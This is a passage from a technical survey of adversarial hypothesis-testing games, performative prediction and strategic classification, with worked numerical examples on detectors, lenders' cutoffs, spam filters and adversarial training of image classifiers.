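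The two classes of the earlier Gaussian game, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, have a margin of 4, equivalent to moving every malicious reading by 2. If L is 1, the attacker can shift the malicious mean only to 0. With equal priors, a classifier that sees one attacked reading errs 31 per cent of the time, while one that averages 100 readings errs less than once in a million trials. The error that rises smoothly in the single-input game therefore rises in a step when the samples are long. The position of this step is stable because the margin changes smoothly with the means and standard deviations.

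### A limit on the largest change

A limit on the average change suits an attacker who must keep the total damage low. In image forensics, one badly altered pixel may reveal the attack, so Barni and Tondi also consider a limit on the largest change to any symbol. The margin is then W∞, the distance that matches the budget ε of the earlier sections. For values on a line, matching the lowest values of one source with the lowest of the other and working upwards is optimal under both kinds of limit.

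This margin is much less stable when the sources change. In the binary example, turning a one into a zero is a change of size 1, however few symbols change. The margin is therefore 1 for shares of 10 and 30 per cent, 1 for shares of 10 and 10.01 per cent, and 0 for equal shares. Under the average limit, the margins for these three pairs are 0.2, 0.0001 and 0.

### Sources known only from training data

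A defender rarely knows the benign distribution exactly. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) studies a game in which both players know it only from training sequences. The defender pools the test sequence with the training sequence and measures how far each diverges from the pool. For any fixed λ, this test accepts more sequences than the test with a known source, which helps the attacker. This result holds whether the players share one training sequence or have independent ones.

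As λ goes to zero, however, the two accepted regions shrink to the same point. The 2014 paper concludes that the margin is unchanged, provided the training sequence grows in proportion to the test sequence. But the defender's miss probability falls more slowly. In the binary example with L = 0.10, a training sequence as long as the test sequence lowers the best miss exponent from 0.037 to about 0.024.

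Corrupted training data do shrink the margin. Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, let the attacker add fake samples until they make up a share α of the training sequence. For binary sources with shares p and q of ones, the margin becomes

|p − q| − α/(1 − α), or zero if that is negative.

With shares of 10 and 30 per cent, making 5 per cent of the samples fake cuts the margin from 0.2 to 0.147. If one sample in six is fake, the margin falls to zero and the attacker does not need to alter the test sequence.

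An attacker who can replace chosen samples does more harm, reducing the margin to |p − q| − 2α. The false samples account for one α, and the other arises because a defender who must keep false alarms rare under any corruption has to accept sequences that differ from the training data by that much. Replacing 10 per cent of the samples is therefore enough in this example. (For shares of 0.3 and 0.7, the paper gives a critical replaced share of 0.1, but its formula gives 0.2.) The margin shrinks steadily as α grows, so a slight misjudgement of α matters little unless L is already close to the margin.

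### Attackers who alter both sources

Some attackers want false alarms as well as misses. A forger may remove one camera's traces from a photograph and plant another's, and an intruder may flood a detector with harmless traffic that looks malicious. In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) give the attacker an allowance L₀ for altering benign sequences and L₁ for altering malicious ones.

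If the attacker's changes are measured by a true distance, the defender can tell the sources apart only when their earth mover's distance exceeds L₀ + L₁, the attacker's total allowance across the two sources. How this total is divided does not matter. Squared error is not a true distance, because two steps of 1 add up to 2 while a single step of 2 counts as 4, so splitting the changes between the two sources helps the attacker. Tondi and colleagues prove that the attacker can never merge sources more than (√L₀ + √L₁)² apart. Two Gaussian sources with equal spreads reach this bound. If their means are −1 and 1, an allowance of 1 on each side is enough to merge them.

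When the defender must keep false alarms below a fixed exponential rate, the best rule is again dominant, but it now depends on L₀. The defender flags a sequence only if no benign-looking sequence lies within L₀ of it. In the binary example, an L₀ of 0.05 raises the threshold from 13 to 18 per cent. Changing L₁ still does not affect the rule. In a second version of the game, the defender minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. The best rule then depends on both sources and both allowances, but the same pairs of sources remain distinguishable.

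The attacker also has a dominant strategy, which requires no knowledge of the sources or the defender's rule. In the binary case, the attacker picks at random from all permitted pairs of numbers (how many ones to turn into zeros and how many zeros to turn into ones), then flips that many of each symbol in random places. The number of pairs grows only as a power of n, so the chance of picking a harmful pair shrinks too slowly to affect the exponent.

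This dominance holds only on the exponential scale. With 1,000 symbols, L₁ = 0.21 and the 13 per cent threshold, about one permitted pair in fifty gets a typical malicious sequence past the classifier. The random attack therefore succeeds about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent for an attacker who knows the rule.

### An attacker who chooses a distribution at a cost

*Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, by Yasodharan and Loiseau, replaces the allowance with a penalty c(q). The attacker picks a distribution q from a permitted set, and the defender sees n independent samples from q. The attacker's payoff is the miss probability minus c(q), while the defender minimises a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. The permitted set excludes the benign distribution, so the attacker can never imitate it perfectly.

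A mixed equilibrium exists under mild conditions, though a pure one may not. As n grows, the defender catches nearly every attack, so the attacker gains almost nothing from disguise and moves to q*, the distribution it would choose if detection did not matter. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that the error at any equilibrium then has the same exponent as in an ordinary test between the benign distribution P₀ and q*. This exponent is the Chernoff information, the divergence between either distribution and the intermediate point where the two divergences are equal. The full version of *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) proves that the exponent is D(P₀‖q*) if the defender instead fixes the false-alarm rate and minimises misses.

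In the first numerical example, half of the benign symbols are ones. The attacker may choose any share of ones from 0.7 to 0.9, and 0.8 carries the smallest penalty. The computed exponents approach the predicted value of about 0.05, which means the error falls like e^(−0.05n). With the false-alarm rate fixed, the formula gives an exponent of 0.22.

The theorem also requires every permitted distribution to lie on the malicious side of the boundary between P₀ and q*. The second example breaks this condition. The attacker may choose any share q from 0.6 to 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 3 × (0.9 − q), which is zero at 0.9. The boundary in the ordinary test would be near 0.73. An attacker who chose 0.7 would incur a penalty of 0.6 but, with long samples, escape almost every time, for a net gain of 0.4. The defender therefore has to lower the boundary and accept more false alarms, and the exponent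 settles near 0.03 instead of the predicted 0.11.

Where the theorem holds, changing the prices doesn't affect the exponent as long as q* remains the cheapest distribution. But if two distributions are almost equally cheap, a tiny change in prices can switch which one is cheapest and change the exponent substantially. Suppose the permitted shares run from 0.75 to 0.9, and 0.8 and 0.9 have nearly the same price, which is lower than all the others. The exponent is 0.05 if 0.8 is slightly cheaper, and 0.11 if 0.9 is. As in the game of paid disguise, two attacks that suit the attacker equally well can differ greatly for the defender. The theorem excludes exact ties by requiring a single cheapest distribution.

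### Order, memory and sample length

Barni and Tondi restrict the defender to first-order statistics, the frequencies of single symbols. For memoryless sources, this restriction does not affect the margin. If the attacker's allowed distortion is below the margin, frequencies are enough to tell the sources apart. Above the margin, the attacker can apply the transport plan with the least distortion to each symbol independently at random, for instance by turning each 1 into a 0 with probability two-thirds. The resulting sequence has almost the same distribution as a benign one, including the order of its symbols, so no detector can do much better than guessing. The restriction may still affect the exponents, because an attack can make symbols depend on one another even if the source did not.

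Real sources usually have memory. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and so do successive requests from the same user. A source that strictly alternates zeros and ones has the same frequencies as a fair coin, so the margin between them is zero, yet a few dozen symbols are enough to tell them apart. Similarly, an attack that matches every pixel frequency may still be detectable if it disturbs the relations between neighbouring pixels. For sources with memory, then, the margin can understate how strong an attack a better detector could withstand. Tondi and colleagues expect their results to extend to the frequencies of pairs and longer blocks, and name Markov sources, in which each symbol depends on the one before, as a next step.

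The margin also applies only in the limit of long sequences. In the binary example at L = 0.19, just below the margin, the exponent is 0.00035, so the defender needs roughly 29,000 symbols to reduce the miss rate to one in a thousand, far more than a spam filter gets from a 200-word message.

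## Retraining against an attacker who responds

Most defenders collect recent attacks, refit the classifier to them, and refit again when the attackers adapt, rather than working out an equilibrium in advance. Whether this retraining converges, and how far a change in the attack shifts the classifier it converges to, depends on how much each new classifier changes the data.

### From a classifier to the data it induces

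Let θ be the list of numbers that defines a classifier, such as the weights of a linear rule. Let D(θ) be the distribution of labelled data after the defender uses θ and the attackers respond. Retraining replaces θ with the classifier that has the lowest average loss on D(θ). The classifier is stable under retraining if this step returns θ.

The map from θ to D(θ) is s-sensitive if, for any two classifiers θ and θ′,

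W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s · ‖θ − θ′‖.

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, simulate loan applicants who lower each feature they control by *s* times the weight that a default predictor puts on it. If the lender changes the weight on one of these features by 0.1, that feature shifts by 0.1 times *s* for every applicant.

A theorem of Perdomo and colleagues from 2020, which founded the study of performative prediction, says when retraining settles. It assumes a loss with two properties. The loss must be strongly convex, so that its slope in θ rises by at least γ for each unit that θ moves. It must also be smooth, so that this slope changes by at most β for each unit that a data point moves. Define

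κ = sβ/γ.

If κ is below 1, there is exactly one stable classifier, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The proof bounds how far the best classifier moves when the data change. If the data move by a W1 distance of w, the slope of the average loss at the old best classifier goes from zero to at most βw. The slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance between classifiers, so the new best classifier is at most (β/γ)w away. Two classifiers a distance r apart induce data at most sr apart, so retraining brings them to within (β/γ)sr = κr of each other. Retraining leaves the stable classifier unchanged, so each round multiplies the distance to it by at most κ.

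### How far a changed attack moves the stable classifier

Suppose the attackers change their methods, and every induced distribution moves by a W1 distance of at most δ. Let θ* be the old stable classifier and θ̃ the new one. Retraining from θ̃ on the old attackers' data gives a classifier within κ‖θ* − θ̃‖ of θ*. Retraining from θ̃ on the new attackers' data gives θ̃ itself, and the two results differ by at most (β/γ)δ. So

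‖θ* − θ̃‖ ≤ κ‖θ* − θ̃‖ + (β/γ)δ,

and therefore

‖θ* − θ̃‖ ≤ (β/γ)δ / (1 − κ).

This is strategy stability with an explicit constant. Strategy stability failed in several earlier games because of ties, which a strongly convex loss rules out because it has a single best classifier for any data. The factor 1/(1 − κ) appears because the attackers react to each adjustment the defender makes, and the defender then adjusts again by up to κ times as much.

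A scalar case shows the mechanism. The defender estimates a single number θ with the loss (z − θ)²/2, for which β and γ are both 1. The best estimate is the average of the data. If the data induced by θ average 1 + aθ and otherwise keep their shape, retraining is the rule

θ ← 1 + aθ,

κ equals a (for a between 0 and 1), and the stable point is 1/(1 − a).

| Reaction a | Stable point | Rounds to get within 1% of it, starting from 0 | Shift in the stable point if attackers add 0.1 to every reading |
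|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 1 |

Raising a from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the stable point by 0.04, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.91 moves it by 1.1. The bound is exact in this example. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the stable point from 2 to 2.5. With the defender held at 2.5, the same change in a shifts the data by 0.25, so the bound is 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which equals the actual move. At a = 1 there is no stable point, and the estimate grows by one each round. At a = −1 the stable point is ½, but a defender who starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 and never reaches it.

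This example is estimation with squared loss, but the bound also covers a classifier trained with any loss that meets the conditions, such as logistic loss with a penalty on large weights over a bounded range of data. Each data point includes its label, which the attacker cannot change, so the shift can be bounded class by class. If the attack moves the benign class by δ₀ and the malicious class by δ₁, both in W1, then δ is at most π₀δ₀ + π₁δ₁. For example, if a fifth of inputs are malicious and only those inputs shift, by 0.1, then δ is at most 0.02. Sensitivity averages over the classes in the same way, so retraining is steadier when attacks are rare. A defender who reweights the training data to count both classes equally loses that advantage.

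A heavier penalty on large weights raises γ and so lowers κ, but it also shifts the stable estimate. In the scalar case with a = 0.9, adding θ²/4 to the loss cuts κ from 0.9 to 0.6 and moves the stable estimate from 10 to 1.67, even though the data induced by the new estimate average 2.5. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that enough added regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

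### When the response jumps

Real responses often come from people or programs that want a particular label. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models these responses as a game between a "Jury", who publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who may change an input at a cost before the Jury classifies it. One of its examples is school admission. The number of books at home predicts success at school, but parents who learn that the school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones. The Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

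Such an attacker either moves to the cutoff or doesn't move at all. Suppose a group of applicants all have a credit score of 40 and will raise it by up to 20 points to get a loan. With a cutoff of 60, they all move to 60. With any higher cutoff, even 60.01, they all stay at 40. An arbitrarily small change in the classifier can therefore shift the group's data by 20 points, so no finite s bounds the response. If scores are spread out smoothly, only a few applicants give up when the cutoff rises slightly, and the data shifts gradually in W1. But the applicants who do move cluster at the cutoff, where the loss of a lender who counts mistakes changes abruptly, so the theorem's other condition fails.

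Jumps can remove the stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* includes an example from the 2020 work in which the defender again estimates a number with squared loss. Every outcome is 1 if the estimate is at most ½, and 0 if it is higher. Schools can produce this pattern when they help the students whom a model expects to drop out, because those students then graduate. No estimate matches the outcomes it produces, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

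A lender can meet the same problem. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an applicant with true score x has an x per cent chance of repaying. Applicants can game the score by adding up to 20 points to reach the cutoff, which does not change their chance of repaying. The lender picks a whole-number cutoff to minimise mistakes. If everyone games the score, every cutoff from 60 to 70 is stable. At a cutoff of 65, applicants with true scores of 45 to 65 all score 65 and repay 55 per cent of the time on average. Nobody scores just below the cutoff, so the lender has no reason to lower it.

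Now suppose one applicant in ten never games the score. When the cutoff is 65, the lender sees some of these applicants with scores between 50 and 65, who are more likely than not to repay, and lowers the cutoff to 50. Gamers with true scores of 30 to 50 then raise their scores to 50 and mostly default, so the lender raises the cutoff to 51. The cutoff keeps rising a point at a time to 60 and then falls back to 50, so no cutoff is stable. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves more generally that stable classifiers cease to exist once any positive fraction of randomly chosen people stop responding strategically.

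They trace the problem to the assumption that people know the rule exactly and respond perfectly. In their alternative, each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, with independent errors. This spreads out the people who would otherwise cluster at the cutoff, so a stable point exists again. If each applicant in the example misjudges the cutoff by a normal error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the stable cutoff is about 57.6 when everyone games the classifier and 57.2 when a tenth do not.

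The evidence for such noise is fairly good where people respond as individuals. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to credit scores from 2003, which don't cluster at 620 even though many lenders used that cutoff for their best rates. Scores on New York's school exit exams did cluster at the pass mark, because teachers who knew the mark raised scores to just above it while grading. The cluster disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. A spammer who can test messages on a copy of the filter probably resembles those teachers more than ordinary borrowers, so the noisy model may be too optimistic in security.

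### A training method that keeps reversing itself

Researchers commonly defend image classifiers with adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the worst permitted change to each training example and updates the model on the changed examples. If the attacker and the classifier each fully optimise in turn, this is retraining against a best-responding attacker. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) shows that such retraining can fail even for a linear classifier.

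Their game is set up like the Gaussian game with several features, except that the features need not be normally distributed. The attacker can still change each feature by at most ε. A feature is robust if the absolute value of its mean is greater than ε, and non-robust otherwise. The classifier minimises the hinge loss, a standard convex loss, plus a penalty on large weights, and the attacker maximises the same quantity.

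The worst attack on a linear classifier pushes each feature by ε against the sign of its weight. For a non-robust feature with a positive weight, this moves the class means past each other, so retraining gives the feature a negative weight, or zero at best. The attacker then pushes the other way, and the next retraining makes the weight positive again.

The cycle is easy to compute for the Gaussian classes with means (1, 0.2) and standard deviation 1. At ε = 0.5, the second feature is non-robust. With equal priors, the best weights on shifted data are proportional to the shifted means.

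| Round | Weights after training | Error on the data used for training | Error after the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, no attack | (1, 0.2) | 0.154 | 0.333 |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.280 | 0.473 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.195 | 0.481 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.280 | 0.473 |
| Equilibrium | (0.5, 0) | 0.309 | 0.309 |

Each round of retraining looks successful until the attacker responds. The classifier then does little better than chance, and worse than the defender's original classifier.

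Balcan and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium nevertheless exists, that its classifier is unique, and that this classifier gives every non-robust feature zero weight, as in the Gaussian games. At equilibrium the attacker uses only part of its budget on the weak second feature, shifting it by exactly 0.2. This makes the feature's two class means equal, so the classifier has no reason to use it. Because the classifier gives the feature zero weight, the attacker is indifferent to the size of the shift. The equilibrium depends on this indifference, as a mixed equilibrium does, but it also requires a shift of exactly 0.2, which a best-responding attacker has no reason to choose over any other. If the attacker leaves zero-weight features alone, the second feature returns to its mean of 0.2. Retraining from (0.5, 0) then gives (0.5, 0.2), and the cycle starts again.

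The cause is the same kind of jump as at the credit cutoff. When the weak feature's weight crosses zero, the attacker reverses the direction of its 0.5 shift, so an arbitrarily small change in the classifier moves each class by a distance of 1.

In the synthetic experiment, one feature matches the label 70 per cent of the time. About 2,000 others have means of 0.01 and standard deviations of 0.01, and ε is 0.02. Together the weak features identify the class almost perfectly when nobody attacks. Alternating training reached 100 per cent accuracy without an attack and 0 per cent under attack. Writing the worst attack into the loss as a formula and minimising that loss directly gave about 70 per cent in both cases, the accuracy of the one robust feature alone.

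They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, with an attack budget of 64/255 of the brightness range. After ten rounds, the direct method classified about 80 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 20 per cent for alternating training. At 96/255 the figures were around 50 per cent and zero, and at 128/255 both methods failed completely.

With a single small update between attacks, the two methods were about equally robust. A second update reduced the robustness of alternating training by 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total reduction to almost 20. Alternating training therefore fails because it updates the classifier too much in response to each attack, and the usual practice of taking small steps avoids some of this failure.

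### Existence, computation and averaging

A stable classifier can exist even when κ is far above 1. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, argues this in the forum post *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*. Her argument assumes that the learner chooses from a compact, convex set of hypotheses, that the loss is convex, and that the adversary's distribution over examples changes continuously with the hypothesis. Each hypothesis induces a distribution of data, and the set of hypotheses that do best on that data is convex because the loss is convex. Berge's theorem supplies the continuity that the argument needs. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some hypothesis is among the best on the data it induces, so it is stable. The argument places no limit on how strongly the adversary responds. When κ is below 1, the stable classifier is also unique, retraining converges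 to it, and the bound on the effect of a changed attack holds. The argument doesn't apply to the lender's cutoff, because the response there is not continuous and the count of mistakes is not a convex loss.

The post left open when a learner can find such a point efficiently, and Anagnostides and colleagues answer much of this question. Finding an approximately stable classifier is PPAD-complete once κ slightly exceeds 1, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The problem becomes hard at values of κ closer to 1 as the classifier is required to be closer to stable. At an accuracy of 0.001 in their measure, it is already hard when κ is allowed to be as large as about 1.07.

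Their construction uses squared loss, so retraining returns the average of the induced data. They start from a hard equilibrium problem and place the data a tiny step from the current classifier, in the direction that problem prescribes. The tiny step keeps κ near 1, but the classifier stops moving only at a solution of the hard problem. The problem stays hard even if the average responds linearly to θ. In that case the difficulty comes from parameters reaching their limits, because without limits one would only have to solve a system of linear equations. They also prove that any method that learns about the response only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

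These are worst cases over all possible responses. How hard it is to find a stable classifier in the standard strategic classification game is still an open question, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect it may be easier. They prove that the problem is hard in a variant where the institution also sets the cost of gaming, for example through audits and penalties.

A defender can avoid both the hardness and the missing stable points by keeping a collection of classifiers and drawing one at random. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves this using regret, which is a learner's total loss over T rounds minus that of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard methods keep regret small on any sequence of data, including data that react to the learner's last choice. If the defender runs such a method for T rounds and then draws uniformly from the T models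 it produced, no single model can improve on the draw's expected loss by more than the regret divided by T, averaged over the data these models induce. The proof needs no assumption about how the data respond, so the result holds even when a small change in the classifier causes a large change in the data.

In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1, the estimate alternates forever if it is refitted to only the latest data, but refitting to all past data works. The estimates settle into a pattern of ½ followed by a value just above it. Half the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, and ½ is the best single estimate for that mix. The theorem bounds the remaining gap at 0.056 after 100 rounds. Refitting to all past data also helps in the two-feature game. Over many rounds the attacker pushes the weak feature in both directions, so its average in the accumulated data shrinks towards zero, and its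 weight shrinks too.

This mixture differs from the mixed equilibria of the earlier section, in which the attacker had to act without seeing which classifier was drawn. Here the data respond to the model drawn, so randomising doesn't hide the model from the attacker. It only makes the classifiers right on average about the data they jointly produce, and a defender who looked at one model's data alone might still want to change that model. The theorem also needs a deterministic learning method with low regret, which exists for convex losses but not when the loss is a count of mistakes.

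### Retraining on worst-case data

A defender sees only a sample from D(θ), and that sample may be noisy or slightly out of date. Wang and colleagues therefore retrain against the worst distribution near the sample. In each round, an imagined adversary moves each data point to maximize the loss minus λ times the squared distance it moves. The defender then refits the model to the moved points.

This protects against errors in the data but makes the known condition for convergence harder to meet, because the imagined adversary also reacts to the classifier. With the scalar loss above, s = 0.5 and λ = 5.5, their formula gives a contraction factor κ′ of 0.65, compared with κ = 0.5 for ordinary retraining. For fixed λ, if the defender finds each worst-case point only to within a distance τ, the classifier ends up within (β/γ)τ/(1 − κ′) of the stable one. The bound for a changed attack has the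 same form, because a persistent error in the data acts like a small permanent change in the attackers' behaviour.

In simulations with a public set of credit records, robust retraining converged within 20 rounds at every sensitivity tested, from 1 to 100. It took two or three rounds at low sensitivities and oscillated more at high ones. A version that takes one gradient step per round was slower, and at a sensitivity of 100 it kept oscillating. Robust training was more accurate than ordinary training when applicants responded, but less accurate when they did not. The simulated applicants respond in proportion to the weights, so the experiments do not test retraining against a response that jumps.

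### A stable classifier may not be the best one

Taylor warns that an equilibrium hypothesis need not minimise the loss, because another hypothesis might lead the adversary to produce easier examples. The literature calls a classifier performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data it induces. A Stackelberg leader would choose such a classifier.

The two solutions can differ even when κ is below 1. In the scalar case with a = 0.5, suppose a higher θ also makes the data noisier, with a standard deviation of θ/2. Retraining still settles at 2, the average of the data it induces, with an average loss of 0.5. An estimate of 1 induces data that average 1.5, so it is too low, but those data are so much less noisy that the average loss is only 0.25. A defender who retrains from there will gradually return to 2. Wang and colleagues bound the distance between the two solutions by 2sL/γ,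 where L is the greatest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves, so the distance is small when the data respond weakly.

In a zero-sum game, a stable classifier always has the lowest possible worst-case loss, because it forms a Nash equilibrium with the worst attack against it. Not every classifier with that loss is stable, however. In the two-feature game, the weights (0.5, 0) had the lowest worst-case loss, but retraining could still change them.

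Good borrowers and the lender both gain from a loan, so the lender's problem is not zero-sum. When a tenth of applicants never game the score, the best cutoff is 68, with an error of 0.254 after applicants respond. Retraining makes the cutoff cycle between 50 and 60, where the error ranges from 0.260 to 0.286. To stay at 68, the lender has to ignore data showing that applicants with scores in the fifties who haven't changed their scores usually repay.

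Such a policy also burdens applicants. If everyone games, the best cutoff is 70, and applicants with true scores between 50 and 70, most of whom would repay, must inflate their scores to get a loan. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the average cost that qualified people incur the social burden. They prove that, within a broad class of models of behaviour, assuming perfectly rational responses leads to the optimal rules with the highest social burden.

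Finding the best classifier, unlike retraining, requires a theory of how people respond, and that theory can be wrong. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures that result. Over-defence means guarding against gaming that does not happen, for instance because people dread the effort more than they value the reward. Under-defence means that people game more than the model predicted. With a cutoff of 70, the lender expects applicants to add up to 20 points and expects an error of 0.25. If nobody games, the lender rejects good applicants and the error is 0.29. If applicants add up to 30 points, the error is 0.26. A misjudgement of h points adds (h/100)² to the error, so a small misjudgement has little effect.

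Hardt and colleagues found similar tolerance in tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier, built around a rough guess at how hard each change would be for a spammer, beat a standard one even when the guess was well off and the spammers gamed it only a little.

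## Trained classifiers tested against an attack they were not built for

The spam-review test of Hardt and colleagues is an example of a common experiment in which researchers train a classifier for an assumed attack, hold it fixed, and measure its errors under a different attack. Such experiments can cover text and image classifiers that are too complicated to solve exactly, but error rates are only indirect evidence of how far an equilibrium has moved.

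### Spam filters built for an equilibrium

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models a spam filter and email senders as players who move at the same time. The filter minimises a smooth loss plus a penalty on large weights. The senders minimise the spam scores of their messages plus a penalty on the average squared distance between the original and altered messages.

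If such a game has several equilibria and each side follows a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly. With logistic loss and every message counted equally, the equilibrium is unique if the product of the two penalty coefficients is at least 1. Heavy penalties make each side respond weakly to the other, much as κ below 1 did for retraining. The condition is stricter than necessary, since runs from random starting points still reached the same equilibrium when the product was as low as a quarter. At much lower values, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

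In the main experiment, each filter learned from 400 emails, half of them spam. The simulated senders used a separate sample of 400 emails and made either their equilibrium changes or none. The table gives F-measures, which combine the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam. A perfect filter scores 1. The ordinary filter is a logistic regression that ignores the attack.

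| Email collection | Ordinary filter, no attack | Equilibrium filter, no attack | Ordinary filter, equilibrium attack | Equilibrium filter, equilibrium attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the equilibrium filter does almost equally well with and without the attack. But it does 0.033 worse than the alternative when nobody attacks and only 0.013 better when the senders attack as assumed. It is therefore the better choice on average only if the attack is at least 72 per cent likely, compared with 14 per cent on the mailing lists.

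Brückner and colleagues also tested the filters on real mail that arrived after the training period, which the lending study did not do. They split each collection's later mail into 20 periods, which gave 80 comparisons. An equilibrium version of the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, did significantly better than the ordinary version in 65 of them and significantly worse in two. The gain was small on TREC 2007, probably because the spam barely changed over the three months it covers.

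It is less clear that the equilibrium filters did better because the game predicted the spammers' behaviour. Their advantage shrank as the training sets grew, so some of it may have come from coping better with little data. The senders' penalty, which sets the strength of the assumed attack, was also hard to estimate. Changing it barely affected the filters' performance on the slightly newer emails held back for tuning, so Brückner and colleagues concluded that a defender would need later data or outside knowledge to set it.

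### An attacker who leaves the equilibrium

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) lets both players in this game randomise. The classifier draws its weights from a normal distribution, and the attacker draws the altered inputs from another. The researchers then replaced the equilibrium attacker with one who knows the classifier and makes the most harmful change within a limit. They raised the limit in steps and recorded the share of malicious inputs the classifier detected at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

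Rota Bulò and colleagues compared four support vector machines: an ordinary one, the equilibrium version of Brückner and colleagues, their own randomised version, and a worst-case version designed for an attacker who can alter a limited number of features. The data were pairs of handwritten digits, the TREC 2007 emails, and about 12,000 PDF files, half of them malware. The results are presented as curves rather than a table of error rates.

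On the digits, all four classifiers detected nearly everything without an attack, and the equilibrium version held up better than the ordinary one as the attack grew. On spam, the randomised and worst-case versions held up better than the ordinary one, but the equilibrium version gave no visible protection. On the same spam collection, it had raised the F-measure from 0.960 to 0.968 against the attack it was built for, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different features and samples. The malware results followed the same pattern as spam, except that the randomised and worst-case versions detected slightly less when there was no attack.

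Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the protection to more even weights, which force a spammer to change more words. They leave open whether randomisation makes the weights more even. The test attack differed from the one in the game, but it was less unexpected than it seems, because they had tuned every classifier on validation data under the kind of attack used in the test.

They also warn against insisting on a unique equilibrium. A defender can guarantee uniqueness by raising the penalties, but this weakens the simulated attacker or restricts the classifier, and the resulting boundary may fit too loosely around the legitimate data.

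### When the assumed attacker is too strong

A classifier built for a strong attacker keeps its guarantee against a weaker one but can lose accuracy, as the robust threshold did in the Gaussian game with an 80:20 split. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss in real text. They started from the 2024 model, in which the attacker moves second and, among its best replies, picks the one that hurts the classifier most. That model doesn't limit the changes, so the simulated attacker can turn a spam message into nonsense that no spammer would send.

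Benfield and colleagues added a limit on how far the attacker can alter a message. They use BERT, a language model, to convert each message into 512 numbers, and they require the altered message to keep a minimum cosine similarity to the original. Identical messages have a similarity of 1. In their example, a rewording that preserves the meaning has a similarity of 0.992, and a string of random letters has a similarity of 0.735.

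The classifiers were trained on the oldest 2,000 items in each of two collections, 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006 and about 3.2 million Amazon reviews, and tested on later items year by year. The attackers in this test are therefore the people who wrote the later spam and fake reviews. Of the three limits tried (0.9, 0.99 and 0.999), the loosest consistently gave the worst median performance over 100 random starting points. Allowing the attacker to alter ten training items instead of fewer helped in 2001 and 2006 but hurt in 2002 and 2003.

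Both the limited and unlimited models did better than ordinary logistic regression in every test year, but for the limited model this comparison uses the best settings for each year, which a defender could not have known in advance. In the runs with fixed settings, which are fairer evidence, the limit made performance much more consistent across starting points. The unlimited model needed many attempts to find a good classifier.

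### Image classifiers at other budgets

Image classifiers are usually trained to resist an attacker who may change every pixel by up to a budget ε. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained three small neural networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One was trained against attacks with a budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, another against a budget of 0.2, and the third without attacks. The networks showed a clear order of robustness under test attacks at the same two budgets. The two trained against attacks differed substantially in accuracy under attack, even though their average loss rose similarly as the test attack proceeded. The number of steps the attack needed to make a network mislabel an image distinguished the two better than average loss did.

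Testing at two budgets gives only two points on the curve of accuracy against budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole curve by searching for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each test image. The accuracy at budget ε is the share of images for which that change is larger than ε. The curves of different defences cross, so the ranking of the defences depends on the budget. Moving away from the usual test budget shifted 17 defences on CIFAR-10 by at least five places under a Euclidean limit. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, all ten defences shifted by at least two places under a limit on each pixel.

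They also plot the highest accuracy that any tested defence reaches at each budget, which is a rough empirical counterpart to the value of the game. Where two curves cross, the highest accuracy changes gradually but a different defence achieves it, as happened when the island vanished.

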